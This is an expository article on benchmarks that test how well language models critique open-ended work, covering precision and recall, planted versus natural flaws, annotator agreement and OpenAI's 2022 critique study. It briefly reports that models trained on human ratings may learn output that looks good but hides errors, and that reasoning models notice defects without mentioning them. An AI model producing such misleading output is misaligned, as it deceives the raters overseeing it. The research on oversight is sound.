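# Critique benchmarks for open-ended outputs without verifiable answers

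## What a critique benchmark measures, and what changes without an answer key

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model finds and explains the flaws in a piece of work, such as a proof, a program, a summary or an essay. The model writes a critique, which states what is wrong with the work and sometimes includes a score or a suggested correction. The critic is whoever writes the critique, whether a model or a person. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defined the skill as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries" and introduced an early benchmark for it, CriticBench. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted repairing the flaws as part of the same skill.

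A critique benchmark scores a critic against reference flaws, which are flaws in the work that have been identified beforehand and that the benchmark treats as true. Sometimes a checker can supply them. A checker is a procedure that settles correctness without human judgment, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. CriticBench consisted of arithmetic word problems, code completion and multiple-choice questions, so checkers could do all the marking. Luo and colleagues wrote that assessing a response "remains non-trivial" for summaries and translations. Essays, stories and philosophical arguments have no checker either, so people have to draw up the reference flaws, and they disagree about what the flaws are.

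The measurement matters because developers want to use AI critics to supervise work that they cannot easily check themselves. They train language models partly on human ratings of the models' output, which works only as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. OpenAI warned in 2022 that people struggle to find all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long essay, so a model may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people systematically miss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) proposed a critic model that points out flaws to the human rater, on the assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. By October 2025, using such critics was routine in programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) described an OpenAI review model that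 handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Anyone who relies on such a critic needs to know how much it misses and how often it invents problems. But the critic is most useful where people struggle to check the work, which is also where a trustworthy list of reference flaws is hardest to get.

### A wrong sum and a weak summary

Saunders and colleagues had their models add two six-digit numbers as one exercise. Asked for 505,579 + 900,050, a model answers 1,505,629, but the correct total is 1,405,629. A few lines of code can show that the answer is wrong and locate the first error. Working from the right, the first five digits are correct, but the sixth should be 4. A critique can then be graded on whether it identifies that digit, without human judgment.

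Their main task was summarization. In one example, a narrator admires a quiet king who does every job himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarize the story's setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, a good and active king, and a child who wonders why the king is so different. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

That complaint seems fair, but it assumes that the game is part of the setting and important enough to mention. Another reader might object that two of the answer's three sentences are about characters, when the question was about setting. A third might find the answer adequate for its length. What counts as an omission depends on what the summary is for, which a program can't look up. The benchmark's builders have to choose the readers, write their instructions and decide how to handle disagreements.

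An answer key in mathematics covers only the final answer, so people had to judge the reasoning for *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Experts read model-written solutions step by step. They found a faulty step in 259 (51.8 percent) of 500 solutions to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, even though all 500 had correct final answers. For grade-school problems, the figure was 3.5 percent.

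### Verdict, place, explanation and score

A benchmark can require four different things of a critic, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

A verdict is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the work is flawed. It is the easiest output to score and to guess, since random answers average 50 percent on a balanced test. CriticBench prompted models to write an analysis before the verdict but scored only the verdict.

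The location of a flaw is harder to guess. Zheng and colleagues required the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step was sound. They stopped at the earliest because it is debatable whether the steps that follow count as errors. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later steps may be valid algebra performed on a wrong value. In ordinary prose, the location is usually a marked stretch of text, called a span, and annotators who agree that a paragraph is flawed may mark different sentences in it.

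An explanation states what is wrong and why. Scoring it means comparing one piece of prose with another, so the benchmark needs human graders or a judge model, which is a language model that grades critiques or matches them to the reference flaws.

Finally, a critic may give a response a score, such as seven out of ten, or rank one response above another. Lan and colleagues measured the correlation between models' scores and human ratings. A critic could do well on that measure without identifying any flaws.

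*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can reach the same verdict as a human expert for different reasons. In one case, two models compared two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred the second set and gave four reasons, including that the first set omitted the product's name and exceeded the length limit. Both models also preferred the second set. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name, and matched three of the expert's four reasons. The smaller o3-mini matched none. It praised the emoji and credited the second set for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading.

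The best of 19 models recovered only about 0.4 of the human reasons. The scoring may explain part of that shortfall, because Wang and colleagues allowed each model five reasons and gave credit only for those on the human list. A sound reason that the expert had not thought of earned nothing. Still, o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower than o3 on reasons, even though both were scored against the same lists and chose the right response about equally often.

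Other researchers have found the same gap. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed in *Judging the Justification* that "a correct verdict does not guarantee a sound justification", so they trained judges on the quality of their reasons as well as on their verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge model, gpt-oss, checked an answer for itself when it could not rely on agreement between the participants. When given opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it tended to repeat or defer to them, even when its verdict was right.

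### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the reference flaws that the critic finds. Precision is the share of the critic's complaints that count as valid. Suppose annotators have listed five flaws in a research summary, and a critic makes eight complaints, four of which each match a different flaw on the list. Its recall is 4/5. Its precision is 4/8 if only matches count as valid, but 6/8 if an annotator reviews the other four complaints and finds two of them justified. Counting only matches takes less annotator time, but it penalizes a critic for noticing something that the annotators missed.

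Precision and recall trade off against each other. A critic that complains about everything will catch most of the reference flaws, so it will have high recall but low precision. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Many studies therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either one is low.

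A test of error detection in Japanese news articles shows why both numbers are needed. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, asked models to pick out the sentences that contained a factual error. A small model, Qwen3-Swallow-8B, had a recall of 48.5 percent, slightly better than the 46.1 percent of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4. But only 9 percent of the sentences that the small model flagged were wrong, against 41.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Their F1 scores were 15.2 and 43.8 percent. (The name F1 needs some care. Zheng and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.)

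There is no correct balance between recall and precision in general, because it depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their code reviewer to make comments whose expected benefit outweighed their expected cost. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, its net value is

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where S is the damage that a true finding avoids, V the effort of checking the comment, and F the harm of a false alarm. Programmers ignore a noisy reviewer, so the team gave up some recall for precision. For automatic checks during training, where no human has to read each complaint, they accepted the opposite trade.

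### Planted and natural flaws

A reference flaw is either planted, meaning someone deliberately inserted it into the text, or natural, meaning the writer or model made it without being asked to.

When a benchmark's builders plant a flaw, they know where it is, what it is and what the text looked like without it, which they could otherwise learn only by exhaustive reading. They can therefore measure recall on that flaw directly, and they can also make the flaw hard to find. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

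Natural flaws are the errors that a critic will meet in use, but they can be collected only if someone notices them. The same study had a second set of bugs, which human raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers during ordinary work. These were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to find, which is roughly what one would expect, since an error that nobody noticed could not enter the set. Neither set was a fair sample of the errors in ChatGPT's code, because the contractors had made their bugs unusually hard to find and the raters had caught the visible ones.

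Using planted errors instead of real ones can change the result a great deal. Iwamoto and colleagues at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei studied 234 published corrections and wrote programs to imitate the common kinds of mistake by swapping names, dates, units or numbers in otherwise sound articles. When asked to mark the wrong words, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 52.0 percent on these planted errors but only 16.9 percent on 147 errors taken from the real corrections. The researchers had kept only real errors that a change of wording could fix, so the two sets looked alike on the surface. They suggest that the real mistakes called for more background knowledge. A randomly chosen date may clash with the rest of the article, whereas a reporter's wrong date has already got past both the reporter and the editors.

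A deliberately planted error may not be a real flaw. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a language model inserted errors into scientific papers, and the researchers checked 40 of these errors by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors, and five to be ambiguous. The other seven were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims. This problem is probably more common in essays and arguments, where a changed sentence may express a different but defensible opinion.

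### Agreement between annotators

Without a checker, the usual evidence that reference flaws are real is annotator agreement: how often people who label the same item independently give it the same label. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything flawed will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

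$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 summaries, each calls 70 of them flawed, and they give the same label to 80. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "flawed" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would say "sound" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. This is "moderate" on one common scale, though its cut-offs are a matter of convention. With the same 80 percent agreement, kappa would be 0.60 if each annotator had called 50 summaries flawed, and slightly below zero if each had called 90 flawed, because chance agreement would then be 0.82.

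How much raters agree about a critique depends heavily on what they are asked. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned one specified bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When they had no reference bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

High agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators can miss the same problems. McAleese and colleagues took answers that one rater had called flawless but in which a critic model reported a problem, and showed the critiques to contractors. In 24 percent of cases, the contractors said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6 percent of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the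 first group included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, but raters had evidently been agreeing that some flawed answers were flawless.

When annotators disagree, a benchmark's builders can adjudicate the label, through discussion or another expert, or discard the item. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more if needed to get three who agreed. They still discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, even though the experts had reference solutions. For a creative-writing test, Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 samples and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. The 143 they removed were probably the ones where readers' tastes differ most, and nobody knows how the models would have done on them.

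## OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques of summaries

Much of the later work on critique models starts from this study by Saunders and colleagues. The team trained language models to write critiques, showed the critiques to people who were checking summaries, and measured whether those people found more flaws. Although they weren't building a benchmark as such, they had to decide what counts as a real flaw in a summary that no program can grade. They had a writer hide a flaw in the summary and state what it was, a method other researchers have since reused.

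### The task and its labels

The task was topic-based summarization, or summarizing one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or the duties of a ministry. OpenAI hired contractors, called labelers, to read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles and write one to eight questions about each. They produced more than 6,000 questions with summaries for more than 2,000 passages. OpenAI told them to avoid questions that a reader could answer by keyword search. Usually one question per passage was about something the passage didn't cover, so the right answer was blank.

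A model trained on these summaries then wrote new ones, and the labelers supplied four further kinds of data about them. The Minecraft example contains all four:

- whether the summary has a flaw (yes);
- a critique (the summary should mention that the setting is a video game);
- whether the critique is helpful, meaning that it points out a legitimate shortcoming (yes);
- a revision that deals with the critique (the kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft").

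Helpfulness labels were the most common, with about 42,000 in the training set compared with about 15,000 critiques. OpenAI also used the revisions to test whether a critique leads to a better summary.

The team labeled a summary flawed or sound based on whether the labeler wrote a critique of it, and required one whenever the labeler rated the summary below 7 out of 7. A summary was therefore sound only if a labeler had looked and found nothing to criticize, and a very small flaw could be enough to make it flawed. For example, one summary called property rights and religious freedom "foremost principals", and a labeler accepted as helpful the critique that the word should be "principles".

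The helpfulness labels were also noisy. For one story, a labeler marked "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful and "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. The labeler may have objected to "should", but carelessness seems just as likely.

The team trained a single model on all these tasks by having it imitate the labelers' examples. They wanted the critic to have the same knowledge as the model that wrote the summaries, so that the critic could detect any mistake the writer could.

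### Eight critiques as assistance

For the main experiment, the team collected three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honestly and one to mislead. Six other labelers, none of whom had seen the passage before, then looked for flaws. A different pair reviewed each summary, one unaided and one with eight critiques from the model.

The aided labelers saw the critiques ordered by the model's own estimates of their helpfulness, and they could see those estimates. They could click on a critique to adopt it and then edit it. All labelers had unlimited time and were told to write as many different critiques as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed.

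Labelers found something to criticize in 54 percent of the model's summaries without help and in 78 percent with help. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In an earlier trial that varied the number of model critiques on offer, labelers wrote 0.74 critiques per summary with none, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes each time.

Some of that increase must come from flaws that the unaided labelers overlooked, but some may come from complaints that the unaided labelers would have considered and rejected, or that the aided labelers accepted too easily. Labelers edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted. Most of the additional complaints were minor, although the number of major and critical ones also increased.

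One of the released examples shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The question was what a text says about asynchronous programming, and the honest one-sentence summary described it as a method that Python uses to run several tasks at once. The unaided labeler gave the summary 7 out of 7. The aided labeler adopted a model critique that the summary should explain how waiting tasks release the processor for others, called the omission major, and gave the summary 5. The question is so loose that either labeler could be right. Only one labeler worked on each summary in each condition, so the experiment can't show whether a second aided labeler would have made the same complaint.

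### Asking the writer what the flaw was

The team used the misleading summaries to address this problem. Labelers tried to write summaries that were clearly wrong but in which a reader would need a long time to find the flaw. The flaw was supposed to be severe and could be a false statement or an omission. Labelers also wrote down the intended critiques, usually one per summary.

After the other labelers had finished, the writer judged whether any of their critiques covered the intended flaw and whether each critique was valid. The share of intended flaws found measures recall on planted flaws, and the share of valid critiques measures precision.

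| Critiques of misleading summaries | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques per summary that were also new | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first row is the study's best evidence that critiques help people find flaws. Each figure in that row has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half standard errors if the two groups are treated as independent. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and even the labelers who had critiques missed more than half of the intended flaws. The difference in the last row is within the margin of error.

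Precision hardly changed, which suggests that the aided labelers weren't simply accepting whatever the model offered. But they wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary (calculated from the table).

The method worked as intended on a summary of the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs. The honest version said the ministry prevents offenses by the police service and ministry staff. The writer made the misleading version by replacing the police service with "the judges". The unaided labeler missed the change and complained about two omissions instead. The aided labeler adopted a model critique that identified the error exactly, but rated the flaw as major, while the writer had classed it as minor.

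Other examples are less clear-cut. An article about the Isle of Man Treasury listed nearly 50 responsibilities. To make the honest summary misleading, the writer deleted its last sentence, which gave that total, and called this a major omission. Neither reader mentioned it. But the model's own summary of the same article also listed a few duties without saying there were many more, and its unaided reader rated it 7 out of 7. Readers who don't mention an intended flaw may therefore not consider it a flaw.

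Matching a critique to the intended flaw also takes judgment. One misleading summary consisted of the sentence "Earthquakes can't be predicted." Its writer had said the flaw was that it omitted the specific difficulties of prediction. The unaided reader called the sentence false, and the aided reader called it too absolute. The writer could count both readers or neither as having found the flaw, depending on how strictly they judged the match.

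The method establishes only that the writer made a particular change on purpose. The same writer decided that the flaw was real and judged whether a reader had found it and whether every other complaint was fair. McAleese and colleagues later found that contractors who had inserted a bug in code typically rated their own descriptions of it higher than independent raters did. A second judge in the summary study could have shown how much the 73 and 71 percent figures depended on who was judging. Both figures also come from summaries whose writers knew they were flawed, whereas the rise from 54 to 78 percent occurred on the model's summaries. They therefore don't establish that 71 percent of the aided critiques of the model's summaries were valid.

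Agreement among the labelers gives some idea of the uncertainty. The team routinely shared about 5 percent of tasks among ten labelers to check quality. When labelers compared critiques, they agreed about 75 percent of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. If chance agreement is 50 percent, kappa is only 0.5. These figures do not support the assumption that judging a critique is easier than judging the work.

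The team had first tried a more direct experiment, in which labelers chose the better of several answers with the help of critiques. They treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single person's judgment closer to it. Critiques written by people did, by a statistically significant amount. Critiques written by the model saved time, but their effect on accuracy was small and not statistically significant. Since a clear result would have required far more labeling, the team dropped the task and turned to counting critiques. Finding more flaws is a less demanding test than reaching a better overall judgment, but a developer training a model on people's ratings needs those overall judgments to be better.

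### Recognizing a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model points out all the flaws it can detect. If a model can tell that a summary is poor but can't say why, its critiques won't protect a human rater from being misled.

The team compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer (G), discriminating between flawed and sound answers (D), and critiquing an answer (C). A probability can't be compared directly with a paragraph of criticism, so the team used each ability to select answers and measured the quality of the selection. This technique, called best-of-N, samples N answers to a question and keeps the one that does best on some test. With N = 2, the team's main setting, it works as follows.

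1. For G, take one answer as it comes. Its average quality is the baseline.
2. For D, have the model estimate the probability that each of the two answers is flawed, and keep the answer with the lower estimate.
3. For C, have the model write a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. Keep the answer with no valid critique, or with the less severe one.

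One measure of quality was how often people preferred the selected answer to a single unselected one, with a tie counting as half a win. The baseline is then 50 percent. A perfect selector would reach 75 percent rather than 100, because half the time the selected answer is the very one it is compared with. In general the maximum is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

The gap between recognizing and stating flaws is the score for D minus the score for C. Suppose the model gives the Minecraft summary an 80 percent chance of being flawed and a second summary, which does mention the game, a 30 percent chance. Selection by D keeps the second summary. If the model's critique of the first summary only quibbles about pronouns instead of pointing out that the game is missing, and the human judge rejects it, selection by C provides no basis for preferring either summary.

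For summaries, D did better than C, and the gap stayed about the same across five models of different capability. The larger models wrote better critiques but were also better at recognizing flaws. On tasks with a checker, D did better on a logic puzzle, but C did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI took the result for summaries to indicate that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". The research paper says only that they "may" have such knowledge.

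The caution is warranted because a discriminator can do well without identifying any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that it might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's answers are often criticized. The human ratings used as ground truth are also a problem. If labelers consistently overlook some kind of flaw, a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to overlook it too, and will score better for doing so. A critique that points out such a flaw has to persuade a person who missed it.

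On the other hand, the design gave C an advantage, because a human removed the invalid critiques before the selection. C improved further when the human saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but it still appeared to fall short of D.

A separate test did not rely on ratings. The team paired each misleading summary with the honest one by the same labeler and had the largest model pick the honest one. The model did better when it directly estimated whether each summary was flawed than when it used the score it gave its own best critique, however many critiques it sampled. This is better evidence for a gap, because the labelers' instructions determined which summary was misleading. But the model scored critiques for helpfulness, not severity, so it may have written the right critique and then ranked a minor one above it.

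### What later studies repeated and replaced

McAleese and colleagues applied the intended-flaw method to code in 2024, using the inserted bugs described earlier. They also replaced training by imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write critiques that people rate highly. When they tried to measure the gap between recognizing and stating flaws, the result suggested the opposite of the 2022 finding. They trained discriminators to detect whether a program had been tampered with. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. The team concluded that training a discriminator is not an adequate way to measure a model's knowledge, and left the question of the gap open.

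They also tried comparisons again, this time using test suites to establish which program was correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair without running either, and critiques did not help them significantly. The 2022 comparison task therefore can't have failed only because it lacked an answer key.

Later experiments on assistance used reference labels, which make it possible to separate what people discover from what they accept. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and looked closely at 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Showing people the AI's evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where its verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict,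 they did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. In a later round with more practiced raters, even the evidence made no significant difference. The 2022 labelers had seen finished critiques with the model's scores attached, which is closer to showing the reasoning and verdict than to showing evidence alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern across a wider range of questions. They showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI had little confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Both studies suggest that an increase in complaints, like the one from 54 to 78 percent, doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in flaws found, though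 neither study tested critiques of summaries.

Saunders and colleagues had proposed training critics of critics as a next step. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested critiques of critiques on exam questions. In one mathematics test, a model's answers were right 46 percent of the time. People who critiqued those answers reached 53 percent, and people who worked from critiques of critiques reached 56 percent. Exam questions have answer keys, so the study also moved away from open-ended work. Saunders and colleagues had recommended this too, because they wanted harder tasks with more objective truth, such as coding and mathematics.

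Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers see more directly when a model notices a flaw but doesn't mention it. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models requests with a deliberate defect, such as a question about anatomy attached to a geometric diagram. On average, the models pointed out the defect in only 33.2 percent of cases, and the reasoning models often identified it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Unlike the 2022 models, however, these models weren't asked for a critique, and a model that doesn't mention a defect may still be able to explain it. In a similar test of recommendation requests, *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) found that models detected about half of the faulty requests, but averaged 0.84 out of 1 for identifying the cause in those they detected.

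Planted errors may also overstate how well models notice mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning and gave a correct final answer. When the faulty reasoning was the model's own, one model recovered in 1.9 percent of cases on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the rate was below 1 percent in every other combination of model and test.

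## Two groups of annotators marking errors in the same summaries

OpenAI's 2022 experiment had only one reader per summary in each condition. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), two people marked the errors in every summary, and their marks had little in common. Agreement should have been easy, because the summaries were about a sentence long and the annotators could see the source text.

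### Hotel highlights

The summaries were hotel highlights, which are short advertising lines that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Highlights are supposed to flatter the hotel, so praise such as "a local gem" didn't count as an error. The annotators marked the faulty words and put each mark in one of three categories. The instructions gave an example of each:

- Non-checkable: the description doesn't contain the information. One highlight called a hotel in Tampa pet-friendly, but its description never mentioned pets.
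- Misleading: the highlight takes information out of context. A hotel in Düsseldorf stood on the roof of a car park with 10,000 square meters of greenery around it, and the highlight promised views from "the rooftop terrace and garden".
- Incorrect: the highlight contradicts the description. One put Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport 15 minutes' drive from a hotel in Istanbul.

These categories are hard to distinguish. The instructions classed "Schiphol" as incorrect but the 15-minute drive as non-checkable, because the description gave distances but no driving speed. They also gave calling an attraction 10 km away "close" as a possible example of misleading text, but whether 10 km is close is a matter of opinion.

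The team hired 124 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person checked eight highlights plus two that served as attention checks, which was enough to cover 496 highlights twice. They ran three pilot studies first and paid a bonus to anyone who passed the attention checks. They ran separate rounds for hotels with shorter and longer descriptions.

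Within each round, the researchers called one set of marks Human A and the other Human B. Each set combines the work of many crowdworkers who did eight highlights apiece, so comparing A with B shows how far one batch of workers reproduces another's marks.

### What the F1 scores compare

The researchers had no list of reference flaws they could trust, so they treated one group's marks as the reference and scored the other group as if it were the critic. Two marks matched under the lenient rule if they overlapped, and under the strict rule if they also had the same category. The researchers scored language models against the same human marks.

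| F1 | Longer descriptions, strict | Longer, lenient | Shorter descriptions, strict | Shorter, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B against Human A | 0.199 | 0.340 | 0.106 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o against Human A | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4o against Human B | 0.082 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.289 |

On the longer descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with Human A less than the second human group did, scoring 0.092 and 0.192 compared with the second group's 0.199 and 0.340. On the shorter ones, GPT-4o agreed with each group about as well as the groups agreed with each other. Schmidtová and colleagues' conclusion that no model had reached the level of agreement between the two human groups is therefore right only for the longer descriptions.

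GPT-4o's score also depended on which group served as the reference. On the longer descriptions, the same GPT-4o marks had a lenient F1 of 0.192 against Human A and 0.263 against Human B, which is more than a third higher.

Marks can differ in quality even when F1 is equal. GPT-4o made 298 marks on the shorter descriptions, about twice as many as either human group, and the researchers found that its reasons were often nonsensical. Its recall was high and its precision low, whereas each human group's recall and precision were about equal.

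More recently, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared marks on translation errors and also found that models fell short of people. People agreed with each other significantly better than any of the four models agreed with them. Both people and models agreed more on major errors than on minor ones.

### Why two people mark different errors

An F1 of 0.34 looks like evidence of careless work, but careful annotators could produce it too.

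Agreement between annotators may be low partly because they mark the same flaw differently. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines strict and lenient F1, which give each mark partial credit equal to the share of its characters that the other annotator also marked. Suppose two people object to the terrace in Düsseldorf, but one marks "terrace" (7 characters) and the other marks "rooftop terrace and garden" (26 characters). The short mark scores 7/7 and the long one 7/26, for a lenient F1 of 0.42. If one person calls the error misleading and the other calls it non-checkable, the strict F1 is zero.

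In the hotel study, people who marked overlapping words often disagreed about the error's category. The strict F1 between the human groups was 41 percent lower than the lenient F1 on longer descriptions and 63 percent lower on shorter ones.

Two annotators may also find different real flaws. Suppose a set of texts contains 60 flaws, and each annotator finds a random third of them and marks nothing else. Each makes 20 marks, and about 7 coincide, so F1 is about 0.33 even though every mark is correct. In general, if each annotator independently finds a share r of the flaws and makes no false marks, their F1 is about r.

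Sometimes the instructions don't settle what counts as a flaw. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but the article doesn't mention this. Whether the summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it, depends on how much outside knowledge the reader may use. Ding and colleagues gave such sentences a separate label, which covered about 9 percent of the 2,044 summary sentences in the benchmark. Fewer than 1 percent were ambiguous because of their wording. More careful annotators would still disagree about how much outside knowledge to allow unless they had a clearer rule.

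Overlap alone can't distinguish these explanations from carelessness, so someone has to examine the marks. In the hotel study, only 24 percent of the annotators passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight that mentioned views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Experts from the hotel business reviewed 60 marks and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Carelessness, or at least impatience, therefore probably explains much of the low agreement.

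Better screening may not be enough. Kasner and colleagues asked only crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task to mark errors in short texts about weather, phones and football matches. The researchers checked 108 of these marks and judged 45 percent correct. They also judged about half of a sample of language models' marks correct, but these correct marks had only a 24 percent strict overlap with the crowdworkers' marks (51 percent lenient). A benchmark that used the crowdworkers' marks as its reference would have counted many of the models' correct marks as false alarms.

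### What wrong labels do to a score

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to calculate when the critic gives a yes-or-no verdict on each text. Suppose a critic's true accuracy is a, and a fraction e of the benchmark's labels are wrong at random. The critic's verdict matches the label if both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. Its measured score is therefore

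$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With e = 0.2, a critic that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02, or 74 percent. One that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent. A perfect critic scores 80 percent, and random guessing still scores 50 percent.

Random label errors multiply every difference by 1 − 2e, so the difference between the two critics has shrunk from 10 points to 6. A smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance, so if the two critics' results are treated as independent, the benchmark needs about four and a half times as many items to tell the critics apart with the same confidence.

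The hotel study may contain an example of this loss. In an older set of 120 highlights, each judged by about 20 people, the share of judges who saw a made-up claim had a correlation of 0.67 (in absolute value) with the output of a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. The corresponding correlation was only 0.22 on the 496 highlights with two annotators each. Some of the drop has other causes, since the highlights were different and two annotators can give only three results (neither, one or both found an error). But averaging 20 judgments also removes much of the noise that remains with two.

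Random labeling errors leave the critics in the right order as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but systematic errors can reverse the order. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries contain an error, and the annotators miss the 15 in which the error is minor. A perfect critic disagrees with them on those 15 and scores 85 percent, while a critic that misses only those 15 scores 100 percent.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, give evidence that annotators do make this kind of mistake. Many benchmarks ask people for one label per summary and define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people approve a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence in the summaries of four such benchmarks, then combined the verdicts by taking either the lowest, which follows the official definition, or the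 average. The human labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two benchmarks, but for only three of the five on the other two.

The correlations are indirect evidence, since the models also make mistakes. The researchers therefore picked out summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had rejected at least one sentence. These made up between 2 and 40 percent of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked a sample against the sources and confirmed an error in 61 of 78 rejected sentences. Some of these errors were web page navigation text that had ended up in the summary, which a reader might reasonably ignore.

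Laban, Kryściński and colleagues had earlier found a similar result in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023). They checked 101 news summaries that the AggreFact benchmark labeled consistent with their sources but GPT-4 had judged inconsistent. In 80 cases, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error, so at least 6 percent of the benchmark's labels were wrong. The true share may be higher, because nobody checked the summaries on which GPT-4 and the labels agreed.

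Label quality therefore limits what we can conclude from a score. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that its best judge model scored 84 percent on FaithBench, another set of human-labeled summaries. This score is the average of the model's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to disagreement among FaithBench's annotators and to labels that look wrong, so the score alone doesn't separate the model's mistakes from problems with the labels.

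### What missing flaws do to a score

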